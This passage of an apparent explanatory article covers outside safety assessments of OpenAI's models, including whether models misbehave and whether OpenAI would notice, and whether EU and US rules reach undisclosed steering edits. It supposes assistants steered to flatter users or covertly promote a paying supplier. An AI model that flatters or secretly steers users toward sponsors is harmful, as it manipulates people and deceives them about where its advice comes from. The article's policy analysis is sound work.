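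Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce says its access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published two months before the announcement, recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

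Goodfire's inclusion matters most for steering because its researchers will examine activations inside a leading closed model. But its arrangement is also the least like an independent audit. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, since OpenAI's own staff are the main audience. As announced, all four assessments cover whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice, but not whether the live ChatGPT service runs edits that OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

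### Whether the law reaches a steering edit

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to produce technical documentation, among other duties. In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines on when a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on those duties. The main test is whether the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

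A steering edit uses far less computation than the limit. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion weights and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the limit would be about 2.4 × 10²³. Running 200 texts of 250 tokens each through the model to build a difference-of-means vector takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations, or one part in 300 million of the limit. It is also doubtful that this counts as training. The company would therefore not become a model provider by steering the model to flatter less or to promote a supplier, since both vectors would take equally little computation. Computation is a reasonable measure of the work put into a modification, but it does not reliably show how much the model's behaviour changes.

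A developer that steers its own model is already the model's provider, so the threshold doesn't matter. The developer has to keep its technical documentation up to date, but it's unclear whether a vector added while the model runs belongs in that documentation. The public wouldn't normally see the documentation.

Other parts of the Act depend on purpose or effect, and could apply to a steering edit. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, can take on the duties of that system's provider. A change is substantial if it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose, however little computing it took. A customer-service assistant would not usually be high-risk. The Act also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but not how they have been adjusted.

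Article 5 bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Camargo argues that undisclosed steering doesn't automatically break this rule. A slight preference for one brand may barely affect each customer yet have a large total effect across millions of conversations, and a law that requires significant harm may not fit that pattern well.

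Camargo finds closer models in two other sets of rules. The EU's Digital Services Act makes online platforms explain how they rank what users see, though it doesn't clearly apply to edits inside a chatbot. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's guidance on endorsements calls for disclosure when a commercial relationship could affect how people interpret a recommendation. Camargo proposes extending this principle to AI assistants, so that users can recognise sponsored influence. Payment would trigger such a rule, whether the provider used a steering vector, a prompt or retraining. Regulators would need the provider's contracts and serving records to enforce it, because the assistant's answers alone would not show that anyone had paid.
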